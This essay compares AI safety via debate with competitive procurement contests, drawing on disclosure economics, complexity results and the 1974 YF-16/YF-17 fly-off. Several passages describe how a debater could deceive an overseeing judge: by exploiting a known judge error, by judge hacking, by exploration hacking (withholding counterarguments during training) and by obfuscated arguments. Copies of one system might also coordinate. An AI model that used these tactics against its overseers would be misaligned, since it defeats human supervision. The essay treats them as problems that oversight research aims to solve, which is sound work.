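# Can rivalry between capable agents replace a judge's expertise? Procurement contests and AI safety via debate

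## How AI debate and a procurement contest resemble each other

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a less capable AI model, and the judge decides which has won. Since only one can win, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge may recognise the right answer even if they could never have found it alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

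Governments face a version of the same problem when they buy something complicated. A defence ministry ordering a fighter aircraft knows less about aircraft than the firms selling them, and it deals with this partly by making the firms compete. In *Contracting Fairness*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, the public policy scholar Donald Kettl (2016) put federal contract spending at $439 billion for fiscal year 2015, more than a third of the discretionary budget. Some procurement contests have gone well and others badly, and auditors and courts have often recorded what each bidder knew and what the buyer did about it. These records make procurement a good place to ask whether rivalry between better-informed parties can make up for a judge's ignorance, or whether it helps only a judge who already knows something.

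### The debate game

In the simplest version of AI debate, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the exchange, and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning.

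Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, answer Alaska and Bali respectively. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters do not list every consideration for and against the two places, and Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway, a rule that Irving and colleagues admit would be unnatural in a human discussion. They want a short exchange to stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments, on the theory that two strong opponents will each steer towards the point that matters most. They compare this with the game of Go, where a novice cannot say which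 move is best but can count the score once two strong players have finished.

The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on its central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, the hope is that the game will settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing its approach alone, and that both will be trying to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper does not claim to have proved this, and it treats the claim's truth in any particular setting as an empirical question.

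"AI safety via debate" also illustrates the reasoning with a game about a photograph of a cat or a dog. Two debaters can see the photograph but the judge cannot, and each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice draws a small rectangle and says the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits the previous one, while Alice only has to describe what is there. When the dispute comes down to the colour of one pixel, she reveals it. Often neither debater needs to reveal a pixel, because Bob could immediately expose Alice if she misreported a colour, so his failure to do so amounts to admitting that she is right.

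The judge in that game is ignorant by design, as is the judge in debate generally. A person can show a machine how to do some tasks, and can recognize a good result in others they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip. Irving and colleagues aim at tasks beyond both, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A judge who matched the debaters could mark their answers directly, so a method that needed such a judge could not be used to supervise systems more capable than people. An argument from complexity theory suggests that a weak judge can go very far with ideal debaters, but only above some minimum level of ability. Irving and colleagues left open whether people reach that level.

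Debate is mainly a training method. Once training has finished, the system can state its answer and stop there, without an opponent.

### A procurement contest in the same terms

A competitive procurement starts with a requirement, a document that sets out what the buyer wants and how it will score the offers. Firms submit bids, officials evaluate them and award the contract, and the winner must then deliver while the buyer's staff check its work. American law has tried to keep the contest open. *Remaking Federal Procurement*, by Kelman, who ran federal procurement policy from 1993 to 1997, describes the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which required agencies to advertise widely, let anyone bid and evaluate strictly on criteria they had announced in advance.

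| Stage | AI debate | Procurement contest |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's request | A question goes to both debaters | The buyer publishes a requirement and scoring criteria |
| The rivals' offers | Each debater states an answer | Each firm submits a bid |
| Scrutiny | The debaters take turns attacking and defending | Officials evaluate the bids |
| Decision | The judge names the winner | The buyer awards the contract |
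| Afterwards | The verdict becomes a training reward | The winner does the work and the buyer checks it |

The resemblance is weakest at the scrutiny stage. A debater hears its opponent's statement and answers it, whereas bidders mostly address the buyer and often never see each other's proposals. The rules of debate guarantee each side a chance to point out the other's flaws. A bidder may criticize a competitor's product in a sales meeting or challenge the award after losing, but it has no guaranteed chance to point out flaws unless someone designed one into the procurement.

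Many purchases fail while the contractor is carrying out the work, a stage that has no counterpart in the debate game. Kettl's testimony includes the case of U.S. Investigative Services, which ran background checks on federal employees and was paid partly according to how many clearances it approved. Investigators later found that it had certified unfinished checks as complete, and no losing bidder was there to point this out.

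### The smart buyer

A government that makes firms compete still has to know what to ask them for. In *Sharing Power*, Kettl (1994) criticised what he called the "competition prescription", the belief among reformers of left and right that the market would make public work efficient if private firms did it. He examined a federal telecommunications system, the Superfund programme for cleaning up polluted sites, the Department of Energy's production of nuclear weapons, the government's A-76 programme for buying goods and services, and contracting by states and cities. He concluded that government had largely been a poor judge of the markets it bought from and needed to become a "smart buyer", one that knows what it wants and can judge what it has bought. Vann (2011), in *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's "Smart Buyer" Problem*, reduces Kettl's complaint to three questions that governments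 have failed to equip themselves to answer: what to buy, whom to buy it from, and what they got.

Kelman says a government need not know how to produce the computers or job training it contracts for, but it does have to specify requirements, choose suppliers and administer the contract, which he regards as skills separate from production. Irving and colleagues hope for something similar in a judge, who cannot find the best move but can tell who won. The two accounts differ over how much it takes to acquire the skill. Kettl told the House subcommittee that being a smart buyer "requires smart employees", and that half the areas on the Government Accountability Office's list of high-risk federal programmes suffered from ineffective contract management.

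Kettl's evidence is mostly about thin markets. Riordan, in a review of *Sharing Power*, contrasts pencils, which are easy to standardise and sold by many firms, with nuclear submarines, for which there is little or no competition. Kettl's cases are closer to the submarines. They show that a weak buyer does badly without real competition, but they leave open whether a smart buyer only makes up for missing competition or is needed even when rivals compete hard for the work.

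Van Slyke (2003), in *The Mythology of Privatization in Contracting for Social Services*, goes further and argues that a government can benefit from competition only if it is a smart buyer, with staff who have policy expertise, experience managing contracts and the ability to audit a programme. He warns that governments tend to cut these staff once they contract the work out. His interviews with public and nonprofit managers in New York state do not settle whether competition can work without such staff, because he found both competition and management capacity lacking and so could not observe the effect of either on its own.

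*What to Buy* (2013) compared the ratings of 120 federal information technology investments with five characteristics of their contracts, including the extent of competition, and found no significant correlation with any of them. The study interprets this to mean that agencies have trouble defining their requirements however they run the purchase. The null result alone can't support that conclusion, since the ratings may be a poor measure of success. The study's interviews are stronger evidence, because senior acquisition and technology executives consistently described getting the requirement right as difficult. If they are correct, a contest can go wrong before any rival submits a bid.

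### Four premises

Rivalry can do the work of a judge's knowledge only if several things are true together. The same four premises underlie a debate and a procurement contest:

1. The rivals have opposed interests.
2. At least one of them knows of the flaw.
3. That rival gains by pointing it out.
4. The judge can check the point and act on it.

Opposed interests are the easiest to write into a set of rules. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but decided against it. They had no independent definition of honesty to reward, and two debaters who could both win might agree on a consistent pair of lies. Firms can also collude, so governments outlaw bid-rigging.

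Rivals may be unable to identify each other's errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). One obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know something is wrong. Under the original rules, a debater who cannot name the error loses, so a dishonest debater can win with such an argument. Buhl and colleagues hope that newer rules will help, with one debater breaking its case into smaller claims and the other assigning a probability to each. Rivals may also all make the same error, in which case none of them can point it out.

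A rival who sees the flaw may still keep quiet. A bidder might do better by exploiting a mistake in the buyer's documents than by reporting it, since reporting it helps every other bidder too. In debate, the zero-sum reward should prevent this, provided the debaters pursue the reward. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers a case where they would not. A model might avoid certain good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them. The institute calls this exploration hacking and said it did not yet know how to rule it out.

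The last premise requires the judge to verify a claim against evidence, instead of taking the speaker's word for it, and then to act on the result. Irving and colleagues observe that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never gets to see the coin. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A buyer may have a further difficulty. Under the traditional American rules that Kelman lists, officials were to evaluate proposals only on the criteria in the solicitation. An evaluator could understand and agree with a rival's objection but be unable to count it in the scoring because it fell outside those criteria.

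### Where the comparison is weaker

Irving and colleagues suggest using one trained network for both sides of a debate, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. A buyer cannot arrange for two aircraft makers to be equally good. But two copies of one network will probably overlook the same things, while two firms with different engineers and designs may catch more of each other's errors. UK AISI raises a related concern that separate runs of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

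Debaters also choose what to argue for. Irving and colleagues emphasize that both debaters may defend the same answer, that either may argue the question is too hard to settle, and that neither is rewarded specifically for fooling the judge. A firm has to argue for its own product. If a rival's design is better, the firm's sales team cannot say so and still win, and its criticism of the rival will be selective at best.

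AI debate and procurement contests also differ in how much rivals can see of each other. Irving and colleagues propose letting each debater read the other's activations, the internal numbers a network computes. They expect this would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute before the judge. Bidders have trade secrets, and a firm may hold back even a fact that would help its case if publishing it would let a competitor copy the design. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 set rules under which bidders disclose their cost data to the government, which could take legal action against firms whose figures were not accurate, current and complete. But rival bidders, who would best understand the figures, do not get to see them.

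The number of contests also affects how much a judge's errors matter. A developer can run thousands of debates, and Irving and colleagues would train a model to imitate the human judge so that most of them need no person. UK AISI expects a judge's random errors to average out over that many rounds. Systematic errors build up instead, because training rewards whatever wins, and a debater can learn to exploit a predictable weakness in the judge instead of being right. Researchers call this judge hacking, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes it as a danger arising from people's prior beliefs and intuitions. A government buying one fleet of ships runs too few contests for many bidders to learn its habits in such detail, but also too few for an unlucky misjudgement to average out.

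The buyer is rarely a single decision-maker. Vann studied the programme, contracting and budget offices involved in the same purchase and found strong evidence that each has its own institutional character, which may lead it away from the purpose of the purchase. A rival's warning can reach the office that understands it but not the one that signs the contract.

A winning bidder has to build what it promised, whereas a debater's work ends with the verdict. If the judge was wrong, nothing in the debate itself will reveal it. In procurement, a defective ship can expose a bad choice, and the prospect of having to deliver may restrain a bidder tempted to exaggerate. By the time the evidence arrives, however, the losing firm may have moved on to other work, and the buyer has usually spent much of the money.

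## When theory says competing advocates can replace the judge's knowledge

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) concluded that, contrary to conventional wisdom, a decision maker who hears from competing parties will learn everything relevant only in some circumstances. Those circumstances depend on what the decision maker already knows and how far the parties' interests conflict.

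A decision maker who thinks strategically, knows which variables matter and knows what the informed party wants may be able to get all the relevant facts from a single self-interested source. If the decision maker lacks that knowledge or sophistication, adding competitors is not generally enough. But Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings the decision maker needs both competing sources and a sophisticated scepticism towards them.

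The exception about the parties' welfare would apply, for example, to a harbour authority that divides berths between two shipping companies and wants only what is best for those companies. If the authority is about to choose a wasteful timetable, at least one company would do better under a different one and has a reason to present evidence for it. A procurement officer buys for the public, so bidders have no such reason to correct the officer's mistakes. The officer has to rely on the conflict between bidders, as a debate judge relies on the conflict between debaters.

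All these results concern verifiable information. A party may withhold a fact but can't misstate one, because the decision maker can check whatever it presents. The usual justification for this assumption is that a party caught lying would face a large penalty. Milgrom and Roberts therefore show how competition can remedy omissions, but their result does not extend to a contest of claims that nobody can check.

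### One purchase, four versions

Suppose a town is choosing between two ferries at the same price, the Heron and the Tern. The Heron will save £2 million in fuel over its working life, and its larger deck will bring in another £1 million in fares. But its engine will wear out after ten years, the shortest life of any engine on the market, and replacing it will cost £4 million. The Tern's engine will last as long as the ship, so the Tern is the better purchase by £1 million. The town's staff could check each of these three facts about the Heron if they had the relevant test report or drawing.

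In the first case, a sceptical buyer hears only from the Heron's builder, who hands over the fuel trials and deck plans but leaves out the engine report. The buyer knows that engine life matters and that the builder must have tested it, so they treat the omission as bad news. A builder with a thirty-year engine would show the report. Once buyers expect that, a builder with a twenty-five-year engine will show its report too, because silence would suggest something worse. The same reasoning continues down the scale until only the builder with the worst engine has nothing to gain by showing its report. Economists call this unravelling. The buyer therefore assumes the Heron has the worst engine, one that lasts ten years, and chooses the Tern without hearing from its builder.

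This buyer needs no rival because they already know a good deal. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows that how sceptical a buyer should be depends on how much evidence they expect the seller to have. In a simpler version of the ferry example, suppose half of all engines are sound, and builders always show good test results and hide bad ones. If 80% of builders test their engines, an engine whose builder shows no result has a one in six chance of being sound, because some of these builders never ran a test. If 99% test, the chance falls to about 1%. A buyer who doesn't know how many builders test can't tell which inference to draw, and one who has never thought about engines won't notice that a result is missing.

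If the Heron's builder instead faces a naive buyer, who adds up whatever evidence arrives, the fuel saving and extra fares come to £3 million in the Heron's favour. The town buys the wrong ferry, even though every document the buyer saw was accurate.

The same naive buyer does much better when both builders make their case. The Tern's builder wants the sale, so it produces the report on the Heron's engine. The buyer subtracts £4 million from £3 million and picks the Tern, without having known to ask about engines. Had the Heron been the better ferry, its own builder would have wanted the town to see everything. Rivalry can replace a judge's knowledge when, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) credits Milgrom and Roberts with the general result that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium.

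It depends on the Tern's builder being able to get the Heron's engine report. Gentzkow and Kamenica use an example of two drug companies to show what happens when rivals can reveal facts only about themselves. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company decides whether to let patients find out how well its own drug would work for them.

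| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25% of patients each | Company 1 gets 40%, Company 2 gets 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | Company 1 gets 20%, Company 2 gets 40% | 34% of patients each |

Each company wins more patients by staying silent about its own drug, whatever the other does, so neither reveals anything. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would reveal the facts and patients would be better informed. If each company could instead publish the facts about the other's drug, each would want to, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. A rival helps an uninformed buyer when it can expose the other side's weaknesses. Bidders who never see each other's proposals often can't do this.

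Suppose nobody has tested the Heron's engine in the ferry example. The Tern's builder says it will fail after ten years, and the Heron's builder says it won't. Each would say this whether or not it was true, so the naive buyer learns nothing from hearing them. If the buyer counts only what they can check, the Heron wins by £3 million and the town makes the same mistake as when it heard one seller. If the buyer tries to decide who is right, the outcome depends on their own knowledge of engines or on which builder is more persuasive. A sceptical buyer would struggle too, because a builder who can't prove its claim may still be telling the truth. More rivalry won't help here. The town could pay for an engine test or make the Heron's builder cover the cost of an early replacement, but it would have to know that the engine was a risk.

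### When evidence costs something to show

Advocates may withhold even checkable evidence if disclosing it is costly, as it is for a firm whose evidence would give away a trade secret. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies advocates who can conceal evidence but not lie. Each may hold a separate piece of evidence about the same question, or none. When neither disclosing nor concealing has a cost, adding a second advocate doesn't change what the first reveals.

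A cost of disclosure changes this. A seller with mildly good news now keeps quiet, since the improvement in the buyer's opinion isn't worth the expense. The silence leaves the buyer's opinion lower than the seller knows it should be. If a rival is also going to present evidence, the seller expects that evidence, on average, to move the buyer's opinion towards the truth, and so upwards. The seller can partly rely on the rival's evidence instead of paying to disclose its own, so it discloses even less. The buyer gains the rival's evidence but loses some of the seller's. Kartik and colleagues find cases where this leaves the buyer worse off, even though the seller and its rival want opposite outcomes and the buyer reasons perfectly from whatever it sees.

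Concealment costs have the opposite effect. If auditors or whistleblowers may later expose what a seller hid, the seller will hide evidence only when silence leaves the buyer with too high an opinion of the offer. A rival's evidence could lower that opinion, which makes hiding less attractive, so an extra seller always helps the buyer. As an example of a concealment cost, Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that the American road safety regulator imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Procurement has both disclosure and concealment costs, so a buyer who invites another bidder can't assume they will get more information unless concealment also carries a penalty. In AI debate, a debater has no trade secrets to protect and is rewarded only for winning, so disclosure costs should matter less.

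### What a weak judge can decide with ideal debaters

Milgrom and Roberts's decision maker can check every fact a party presents. Debate is meant for claims the judge cannot check as a whole, and its supporters hope that two debaters will break these claims into pieces the judge can check. The main theoretical support for this hope is a theorem by Irving and colleagues. They replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

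On its own, H can settle only questions in the class P, those a program can answer in polynomial time. If one debater, Alice, can offer evidence x for H to check, the answer to a question q is yes when some x makes H(q, x) accept. This gives the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. When a second debater, Bob, can reply with y, Alice wins if she can find an x that H accepts whatever Bob says, or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each extra turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. The proof is brief because complexity theorists already knew how to write any PSPACE problem as such an alternating chain.

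PSPACE is believed to be far larger than NP. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and counting the prime numbers below some huge number. Irving and colleagues use the prime-counting problem to show how a debate would run.

There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must then say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15, and the two numbers must add up to seven. If she truthfully says four are below 8, she has to say three are from 8 to 15, but there are only two. Bob points to that upper half. Alice says it has one prime from 8 to 11, which is true, and two from 12 to 15, which is false. Bob points to 12 to 15. She says one of the two is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob points to 14 and 15, and Alice has to name one of them as prime. She names 15. The judge divides 15 by 3 and finds that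 it isn't prime, so Alice loses.

The judge can settle the dispute without counting the primes themselves. At each stage they check that Alice's two figures add up to the previous one, and at the end they test whether a single number is prime. There are too many numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ for anyone to go through, but halving the range about a hundred times narrows the dispute to one. Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth from the start, because every false total contains a false part, which Bob can trace down to a single number.

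The outcome then depends on the judge's last step. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91 (7 × 13) is prime, and Alice knows about this mistake. She can overstate the number of primes by one and count 91 as the extra prime. Whenever she divides a range, she gives the true count for the half without 91 and adds one to the count for the half that contains it. Bob can see the lie and challenge the false count at each step, but this leads him to 91, where the judge sides with Alice. In this game, one known mistake by the judge at the last step lets Alice win with a wrong answer every time, even if both debaters play perfectly.

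The theorem also builds more knowledge into the judge than it may seem to. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE *one can choose* a polynomial-time judge that makes debate work. The judge's program is therefore specific to the problem, and whoever writes it has to know what a valid division of the problem looks like and how to test the smallest piece. This knowledge is elementary for prime numbers, but a government choosing a warship has no agreed way to divide "this is the best design" into parts whose values add up.

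Irving and colleagues give one case where dividing up the problem fails even for perfect debaters. Debaters can check a long simulation the same way they check the prime count: Alice states the result halfway through, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. But if each step includes some randomness, Alice can choose the random part so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. A cost estimate built from fifty slightly optimistic assumptions has the same weakness, because a judge who examines any one of them will find it reasonable.

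### How little the judge has to read

A judge may be able to follow a hundred-step debate but not have time to read it all. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the transcript the judge needs to inspect. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must inspect to be sure of deciding correctly.

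In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes out an entire calculation, including every intermediate result. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, looks up Alice's result at that step and the two inputs she used, and checks the step. For a calculation with m steps, the pointer takes log₂ m bits and the lookup takes three more. The judge therefore reads only 23 bits for a calculation with about a million steps, and 33 for one with about a billion.

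Applying the same trick to the judge's own work gives the main result. Alice writes out how the judge's long checking procedure would go, and Bob points to an error in it, so the judge doesn't have to run the procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can decide every problem in PSPACE/poly, which slightly enlarges PSPACE by allowing a fixed hint for each question length. They also show that judges can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on those already read, can read from at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible cases.

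This is good news for anyone worried about how much work human oversight takes, but the result only limits how much the judge must read, not how much they must understand. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, the judge knows the layout of the whole calculation, so they know exactly what a correct step looks like. A procurement official who reads only one clause of a contract may still need a lawyer to say whether it is enforceable. The reduction in reading also depends on Bob, who has unlimited computing power in the model and so always finds an error if Alice has made one.

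### What the judge still has to know

Irving and colleagues don't claim that people are above the threshold of judging ability that their theorem implies. One of their worries is that one debater's refutation may rest on a background belief that both debaters hold but the judge does not. Because a debate follows a single line of argument and the debaters agree on this belief, they may never defend it. For example, two aircraft engineers may take for granted a fact about metal fatigue that an official finds implausible.

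Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, including taking a majority vote among judges, giving more weight to people who prove better at judging, and training judges. They also suggest finding out which questions people can't judge confidently and not using debate for them. A majority vote would reduce mistakes that judges make independently, but not prejudices that most of them share. Irving and Amanda Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), treated the quality of human judges as something to measure. They argued that researchers could learn about judges by running debates between people, before AI debaters were good enough to take part.

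Judges may not need to understand the subject of a debate to decide who is right. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference. They agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of these terms can see that she must be wrong. Alice can't keep moving her objection to other steps, because she began by naming the first mistake in the proof.

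This works because mathematicians have made their concepts precise enough for someone to check an inference by its form. Irving and colleagues concede that some arguments need tools, such as probability theory, that the judge would first have to accept as sound, and that much human reasoning relies on concepts nobody can formalise. For example, an experienced engineer may have good grounds for saying that a design is easy to maintain, but be unable to set them out as checkable steps.

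A related objection is that a false explanation can be short and appealing while the true one takes an hour. But the opponent of a false explanation doesn't have to supply the full truth. They only have to find one consequence that the judge can see is wrong. The judge still has to keep listening until they find it, and the question has to contain something the judge can check in the time available. A question about whether a new hull coating will last twenty years at sea may not. The judge also has to want the right answer, which is a fair assumption about a researcher supervising an AI system but a less safe one about an official whose minister has already chosen the winner.

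The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the judge's position in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice has to choose between two experts who disagree, but can't tell whether most of what they say is true. The novice can still follow how the argument goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence about who knows more, though Goldman recognises that a quick and confident speaker may win an exchange without knowing more. He considers four further kinds of evidence: whether other experts agree, how people who assess experts rate the two, what interests or biases they have, and how often each has been right before.

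AI debate relies mostly on the exchange of arguments. Both debaters have the same stake in winning, so the judge learns nothing by comparing their motives. Asking further copies of the same model adds little because, as Goldman points out, agreement from additional experts counts for less when they are not independent of those the novice has already heard. A buyer is often better placed, because they can hire an engineer who has no stake in the contract and look at how a firm's last three ships turned out. Goldman stresses that a novice can sometimes check an expert's track record without being able to follow the expert's reasoning. For example, someone who could never calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

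John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is more pessimistic about buyers in his essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020). Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year an English dairy farmer used cowpox to protect his family from the disease. The king could have paid almost any price for that knowledge. But a reward would have attracted quacks from all over Europe, and he had no way to tell the farmer from the rest. Wentworth concludes that money can't make up for a lack of expertise if the buyer needs expertise to recognise it in others.

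The story is less damaging to competition than it seems. If the court had offered its reward years earlier and waited for an outbreak, it could have ranked the claimants by whose patients survived, without understanding any of their theories. It would have needed the skill to run a fair trial, with equally exposed patients and an honest record of deaths, but that skill is much easier to acquire than a theory of immunity, which nobody had at the time. Wentworth's argument is strongest where no such trial is possible or where the result comes too late, as it would have for a king who was already ill.

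The theorem holds however far the debaters are ahead of the judge, provided the judge is above the threshold. In practice, though, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expect supervision to become harder as AI systems pull further ahead of their overseers, so they don't plan to rely on human overseers alone (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*).

### Arguments in which nobody can find the error

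Obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the flaw, pose a different problem because they can defeat a judge who can check any single step. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, described the problem in 2020 after running debate experiments with human participants.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can quickly show that the number is not prime, but his test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method would find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but neither of them knows which, so Bob has to guess. Unless he is lucky, he challenges a true claim. Alice then defends it honestly through every later round, and she wins when the judge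 does one division at the end and finds that she is right.

Nobody needs a debate about this number, because the judge could run the fast test too. The problem would arise where Bob has good reason to think Alice is wrong but no reason that the judge can check. For example, an experienced bidder may be sure that a competitor's price is impossible but unable to say which of its thousand cost lines is too low. Irving and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes Bob has enough computing power to find any error.

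Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which sets out the newer rules that Buhl and colleagues hope will deal with the problem. One debater, the prover, divides its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability without having to say which one is false. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

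In the example, Bob could give each of Alice's thousand claims a probability of 99.9%, which is the right figure for someone who knows that one claim is false but not which one. Alice can object that the figure for some range should be 100%. She would be right by a tenth of a percentage point for 999 of the ranges and badly wrong for the other, so on average she gains nothing. Not knowing where the factor lies did not hurt her under the old rules, but now it prevents her from exploiting Bob's ignorance.

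Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that under these rules an honest debater can win with about as much computing effort as its opponent, as long as the argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. Alice's argument is unstable because moving every figure from 99.9% to 100% changes the conclusion from "not prime" to "prime". If the number really were prime, an honest Alice who argued range by range would also have an unstable argument, and she would have to find a different proof.

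It isn't clear how many true claims have stable arguments. An argument that an aircraft is safe because each of several thousand parts will work is unstable, while one that relies on backup systems and generous margins is much less so. The judge also has to decide the claims that the prover and the estimator can't divide further, and the proof assumes that the judge gets those right.

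## Contests settled by a test: the 1974 fighter fly-off and the Army's anti-aircraft gun

The last step of a debate is easiest to trust when the judge only has to read a measurement, as when a novice counts the score at the end of a game of Go. Irving and colleagues add that an amateur who watches two professionals play one game can guess that the winner is the stronger player without being able to assess the moves. Their theorem depends on a last step that the judge can check. For some purchases, a government can create such a step by having the rivals build their products and then testing them.

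These contests are procurement's best evidence in favour of debate. A buyer who cannot design a fighter aircraft can pay two firms to build one each, then fly both and compare the results. The US Air Force did this in 1974 and got one of the most widely sold fighters in history. The US Army held a similar contest for an anti-aircraft gun in 1980, but the Secretary of Defense cancelled the winning design five years later.

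### The Air Force's fighter contest

Between 1965 and 1972 the Air Force lost 36 F-4 Phantoms to enemy MiG fighters in Vietnam. *Combat Relevant Task* (Scrogham, 2014), a history from the Air Force Test Center, describes how a small group in and around the Pentagon, the "Fighter Mafia", campaigned for a light, cheap aircraft that could turn and accelerate better than its opponents. The group relied on energy-manoeuvrability theory, which Air Force major John Boyd and mathematician Tom Christie had developed. The theory uses an aircraft's kinetic energy, potential energy and turn rate to assess how well it can manoeuvre, so people who had never designed a fighter could use it to compare fighters by calculation.

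In January 1972 the Air Force invited nine firms to propose a fighter based on the theory. It limited each proposal to 50 pages of technical data and 10 pages on cost, and it tested scale models in a wind tunnel to check the firms' figures. Five firms sent in six designs. The Air Force at first ranked Boeing's highest, but in April it chose General Dynamics and Northrop to build two prototypes each. It gave them performance goals and left the design to them. General Dynamics built the YF-16, which had one engine and was so unstable at subsonic speeds that a pilot could fly it only with an electronic control system. Northrop's YF-17 was larger and had two engines.

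Officially, the fighter fly-off began as a technology demonstration, with no promise that the Air Force would buy either aircraft. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger turned it into a competition in April 1974 because the Air Force could not afford enough of its larger F-15s and several European governments were looking for a new fighter.

The main part of the test was a mission called the Combat Relevant Tasks. Starting with full internal fuel, two missiles and 500 rounds of ammunition, each aircraft had to:

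1. make four sustained turns at 30,000 feet and Mach 0.9, and three more at Mach 1.2
2. accelerate from Mach 0.9 to Mach 1.6
3. use up its missiles and half its ammunition
4. climb to its best cruising height and fly 500 nautical miles
5. have enough fuel left to circle for 20 minutes at sea level.

A sustained turn is one an aircraft can hold without losing speed or height. Hard turns and supersonic flight burn a lot of fuel, so to complete the mission an aircraft had to fight and still have enough left to get home.

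The plan divided 300 flying hours equally among the firms' pilots, Air Force test pilots and pilots from Tactical Air Command, which would use the new fighter in war. Most pilots and engineers worked on only one of the aircraft, but Lieutenant Colonel James Rider, the test director, and Lieutenant Colonel Duke Johnston of Tactical Air Command flew both.

The two prototypes never fought each other. Michael Clarke, one of the test pilots, remembered them flying together officially only once, for a photograph. The contest was unlike Go, where players respond to each other's moves and a strong opponent will find and exploit a weakness. The YF-16 and YF-17 were more like two runners timed separately over the same course, and a weakness that the tests did not reveal would not have counted against either plane.

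### Why the Air Force chose the YF-16

Only the YF-16 could complete all the Combat Relevant Tasks. Rider attributed this to its greater persistence, meaning how long an aircraft can keep fighting before it runs short of fuel. The YF-16 also beat General Dynamics's predictions. The YF-17 fell short of some of Northrop's, although it could still outmanoeuvre every existing fighter except the F-15. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, Secretary of the Air Force John McLucas selected the YF-16 on 13 January 1975. Aviation Week (1975) reported that Lieutenant General William Evans, the Air Force's head of research and development, explained that the YF-16 had performed better and was about 8% cheaper.

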